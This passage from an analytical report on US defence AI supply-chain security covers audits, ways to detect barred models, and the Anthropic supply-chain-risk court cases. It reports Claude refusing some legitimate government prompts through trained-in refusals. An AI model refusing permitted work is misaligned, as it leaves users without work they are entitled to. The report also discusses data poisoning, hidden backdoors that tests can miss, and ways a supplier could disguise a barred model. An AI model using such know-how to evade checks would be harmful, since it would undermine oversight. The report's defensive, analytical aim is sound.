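Anduril replied that it had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development and that the memo was "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not establish who was responsible for the missing access limits. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and mitigating vulnerabilities. The Army also said it had dealt with the risks (Collins, 2025; Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies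 in early NGC2 prototype*).

These replies are plausible, since prototypes are assessed to find faults early. But they come from the companies that built the system and the service that wants it, so a second assessment by the same official would be much better evidence. Congress was also cautious. A December 2025 draft of the annual defence act would have withheld half of the programme's development money pending further assurances, according to The Washington Times (2025).

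In 2026 the Army declared the system ready to expand, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August every application was going through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment. Army Cyber Command had also carried out assessments alongside the system's tests over the previous year. The reviews address the complaint about unassessed applications, but they don't by themselves show that the system now limits what each user can see.

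### Whether anyone has audited the models

The closest thing to an audit of AI security is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), which examined whether parts of DoD had protected AI data and technology against internal and external threats. Four DoD organisations and two contractors had failed to apply security controls consistently, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD IG*. The Office of Inspector General told the services to monitor their networks for unusual activity and to secure data centres, server racks and the keys to them.

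This advice would make it harder to steal or alter training data, but it wouldn't help anyone find data that was already false. Later reviews looked even less directly at the models. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) dealt with strategy, policy and purchasing, and GAO's 2026 study of AI purchases relied on contracts and interviews. None of these reports includes results from searching a military model's weights for a backdoor, tracing its training images to their source or testing a defence against poisoning, though a classified report could.

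Auditors usually compare what an organisation does with what a rule requires, so an inspector who found 100 false labels at the labelling firm would struggle to name the requirement the firm had broken. The framework that Congress ordered in section 1513 could change this if DoD writes requirements that an inspector can test, such as keeping a record of who labelled each image.

### Who gets inspected

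Fraud investigations focus on companies already under suspicion, so their results can make false claims of compliance look much more common than they are. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) says the investigations it supported targeted contractors and grant recipients suspected of falsely attesting their compliance. For example, if 10% of suppliers seriously overstate their scores, and tips lead investigators to 20% of those suppliers but only 1% of the rest, then out of 1,000 suppliers they would investigate 20 that seriously overstate their scores and 9 that don't. About 69% of the investigated suppliers would have seriously overstated their scores, compared with 10% of all suppliers.

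Settlements can also understate non-compliance, because an investigation depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it, and a five-person company with no security staff may have nobody who could do either. The settlements show that some suppliers overstated their compliance, but they can't be used to estimate how many did.

Government assessors could get a better answer by scoring 59 randomly chosen suppliers and comparing the results with the suppliers' own scores. If none had overstated its score by more than, say, 20 points, DoD could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all suppliers had, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. DoD could assess that many suppliers even with the current shortage of assessors. The MORSECORP case provides only one such comparison, and it came to light because of a whistleblower.

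### Why a high score doesn't prove security

Even an accurate score mainly shows that protections exist. In one test that GAO reviewed in 2018, the weapon system limited users' access by role, as the rules would require. But its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Officials told GAO that security controls are "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the results of attempted break-ins are better indicators than compliance documents.

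The score is still useful, although this objection weakens the case for treating 110 as proof of safety. A company that scores −142 has left so many openings that it would learn little new from a break-in test. Testing makes more sense once a supplier has the basic protections and wants to know whether they work together.

A useful test of the labelling firm would also have to cover more than whether a tester can break in. The prime contractor could give a tester an ordinary worker's account, have the tester change 100 labels on a copy of the dataset, and send that copy through the usual checks. If the prime's engineers accepted the batch, the test would show that the checks had missed the changed labels, which could not be learned from a perfect score.

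## Excluding a supplier as a security risk

Suppliers that fail an audit or settle a fraud case often keep working for DoD. The department can stop buying from a supplier, or end a contract early, without finding that the supplier did anything wrong. But that affects only the supplier's own contracts, and its AI model may also be in products other companies sell to DoD. To keep the model out of those products too, DoD relies on bans passed by Congress or on a formal finding that the supplier is a supply chain risk.

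### The ban on DeepSeek and AI from covered nations

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bans AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model weights anyone can download, and from "covered nations", which in US defence purchasing law are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban extends to contractors' work for DoD, but the Secretary can waive it in individual cases, for example for research. Toh (2025) points out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that another provision of the act stops intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

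Banning models by country of origin means DoD does not have to prove anything about a particular model, which is useful when no test can show that a model has not been poisoned. But the ban also excludes harmless Chinese models and does not protect against poisoned American ones.

It can also be hard to say where a model comes from. RT-DETR, a popular object detector, was developed at the Chinese company Baidu. If the surveillance aircraft's engineers had started from it, further training would have changed nearly all the weights, but the result would still be derived from Baidu's model. The prime contractor should get a written answer from the contracting officer before building on such a model.

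### How to recognise a barred model

A supplier can download an open-weight model, rename it and sell it as its own. The prime contractor should first ask for an AI bill of materials, but the supplier may leave the model out or not know where it came from.

If the prime has the weights, it can compare the file's hash with those of published models, but this catches only exact copies. The configuration file is more informative because it gives the model's dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 both have 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so a match is only a reason to look further.

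The best test compares the weights themselves. Engineers take the same table of weights from both models, write each as a long list of numbers, a and b, and calculate the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy scores close to 1 against the original. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero, which is 1/4,096, or 0.00024, for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. A score of 0.95 would therefore be very hard to explain innocently. A dishonest supplier could reorder the model's units to spoil the comparison, but reordering doesn't change a table's singular values, so engineers can compare those instead.

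Distillation is harder to deal with. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model it had made by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model. A comparison of the weights would trace the model to Meta, although DeepSeek made it. If an American company trained Llama on R1's answers itself, the result would contain no DeepSeek weights, and it would be legally unclear whether the ban covered it.

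With a hosted model, the prime contractor can't see the weights. Asking the model who made it is unreliable, because models trained on another model's answers sometimes give the wrong name. Token counts are a better clue. Many services bill by the token, and model families split text differently, so the prime can send a few hundred unusual strings and compare the billed counts with those from DeepSeek's public tokenizer. But this test could miss a service that sends only some requests to a barred model. A contractual promise, with a right to inspect, is probably more useful than any of these tests.

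### The dispute over two usage limits

The main court case testing DoD's power to exclude an AI supplier involves Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. The facts below come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic held a clearance for Top Secret work and, from July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for DoD had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, DoD asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

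Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the DoD move to another supplier.

DoD held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for DoD, said Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time to request exceptions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Anthropic's chief executive later told DoD that the company had no objection to that use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a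 supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. DoD then gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' DoD work.

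### Two definitions of supply chain risk

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| To what | national security systems | covered information technology products |
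| Effect | surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or its data |
| Notice to the supplier | the statute doesn't require advance notice | before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court that reviewed it | federal district court in California | federal appeals court in Washington, the only court allowed to |

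Under both statutes, the Secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### The California ruling against DoD

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly during a negotiation. DoD argued that the company's hostile public statements and its questions about the operation suggested it might commit sabotage. Lin found no explanation of how those statements and questions would lead to sabotage.

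She also found that DoD had broken its own procedure. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures DoD had considered. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had not given it a hearing first. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had no basis in statute.

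Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against some of the agencies. Her ruling leaves DoD free to choose another supplier by lawful means, and Anthropic had not asked her to restrict that choice. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, Anthropic accepts that DoD may pick its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

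### The Washington ruling for DoD

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic admits to training restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the military operation had also left DoD unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

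The ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. Training a model to refuse certain tasks fits that meaning. The judges held that section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive, though they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

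The majority also accepted DoD's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, National Law Review reports. The majority held that DoD had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards. DoD reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, so it should cover only deceptive and subversive conduct of the same kind. In her view, the majority's reading would let a Secretary make any contractor choose between accepting his terms and being designated a threat. National Law Review adds that an ordinary software company might qualify as a threat because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. But the majority's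 reading follows the broader words Congress chose for section 4713, and the Secretary still has to show that exclusion is necessary. The protection this gives suppliers depends on how closely judges examine his reasons, and here the majority deferred to DoD on national security.

The two definitions explain why the courts could disagree about supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that DoD had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the Washington majority concluded that DoD had acted because the company refused a contract term. Both courts relied on DoD's willingness to keep negotiating. Lin cited an email that Michael sent the day after the designation, which said the two sides were "very close", as evidence that DoD did not really fear sabotage. The majority noted that DoD had pursued the relationship even after Anthropic published articles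 calling for limits on AI, which suggested that DoD wasn't retaliating against the company for its opinions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, based on three earlier reversals. Unless the court intervenes, DoD can continue to exclude Claude, and the California ruling also stands.

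### What a supplier can change or refuse

Much of the argument was about how far Anthropic controls a model that DoD is already using. That depends on where the model runs.

| Supplier's power | Supplier hosts the model | Customer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| train refusals in before delivery | yes | yes |
| change the filters around the model | yes, at any time | no, if the customer runs them |
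| replace the model with a new version | yes, at any time | only if the customer installs it |
| cut off access | yes | no, but it can withhold new versions |
| read what users type | usually | no, unless the customer shares it |

DoD's version, Claude Gov, was close to the right-hand column, although it ran on partners' platforms. In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which DoD did not rebut, that it could not reach a deployed model or see DoD's prompts, and that the model would not change unless someone replaced it. DoD then dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might poison a future version.

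The California court answered that DoD decides when to install a new version and had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate. The second point is weaker, because the TrojAI results and the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues show that tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor. But this is true of any supplier's model, and DoD conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models. The remaining question was whether DoD could trust the company. DoD could reasonably worry that a supplier with strong views about how its model is used has a motive to build them into the next version. It is also reasonable to think that a supplier that states its limits openly and offers to leave is unlikely to commit sabotage.

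Openly trained refusals were enough for the Washington majority, which didn't need to predict sabotage. This is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery, but it can't enforce a contract term inside the model afterwards. In one incident that DoD cited, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

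DoD can test for open refusals much more easily than for backdoors. A planning cell can run its usual requests through each new version of a model and count how many the model declines. The cell can't test requests that nobody has thought of yet, and that gap matters more in a weapon than in an office tool.

None of this gives an outside supplier control over the surveillance aircraft's detector, because the prime contractor trains it and the programme holds the weights. The depot's hosted language model is much more exposed to supplier control.

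### A presidential memorandum on supplier control

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the memorandum requires military and intelligence agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. It also requires them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

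A clause can forbid a supplier to switch off a hosted model but can't remove its ability to do so. To meet the memorandum's aim literally, an agency would have to run the weights on machines the supplier can't reach. This adds a security risk, because every additional site that holds the weights is another place to steal them from. The agency would also have to test and install every fix itself. A clause against later changes wouldn't necessarily cover refusals that the supplier trained in before delivery, so a buyer concerned about these should list the tasks the model must perform and test it on them before paying.

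### What a contractor has to do

The Washington ruling doesn't itself change any contract. The ban reaches contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, and through contract changes and agency requests, as National Law Review explains. If the supplier of a language model were excluded, the prime contractor for the surveillance aircraft would have to:

1. **Establish what the ban covers.** The clause prohibits using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this includes, for example, a personnel system that serves the whole company.
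2. **Find direct uses.** Invoices, access keys and network logs should show which teams use the supplier's models.
3. **Find indirect uses.** The labelling firm's drawing software might call the model, or a package like LiteLLM might send it some requests. The prime has to ask its subcontractors and software suppliers, because its own invoices won't show this.
4. **Remove the model and test its replacement.** A new model may handle the same prompts differently, so swapping one for another is more than a change of settings.
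5. **Report and certify.** A contractor that discovers a prohibited product has three business days to report it under the clause. Some agencies and customers also ask for a signed statement that the contractor doesn't use the excluded products.

Work the model has already done is harder to deal with. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained Anthropic-assisted work. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said a contractor with a general licence for Claude could still use it to write software for a DoD national security system. But the department was describing the section 3252 designation, which Lin has since struck down, so contractors can't assume that the same applies under section 4713.

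Some companies may find it easier to remove the supplier's products everywhere. Those that don't remove them everywhere should certify only what they have checked. A prime that certifies "no use" without asking the labelling firm about its drawing software could face a claim under the False Claims Act.
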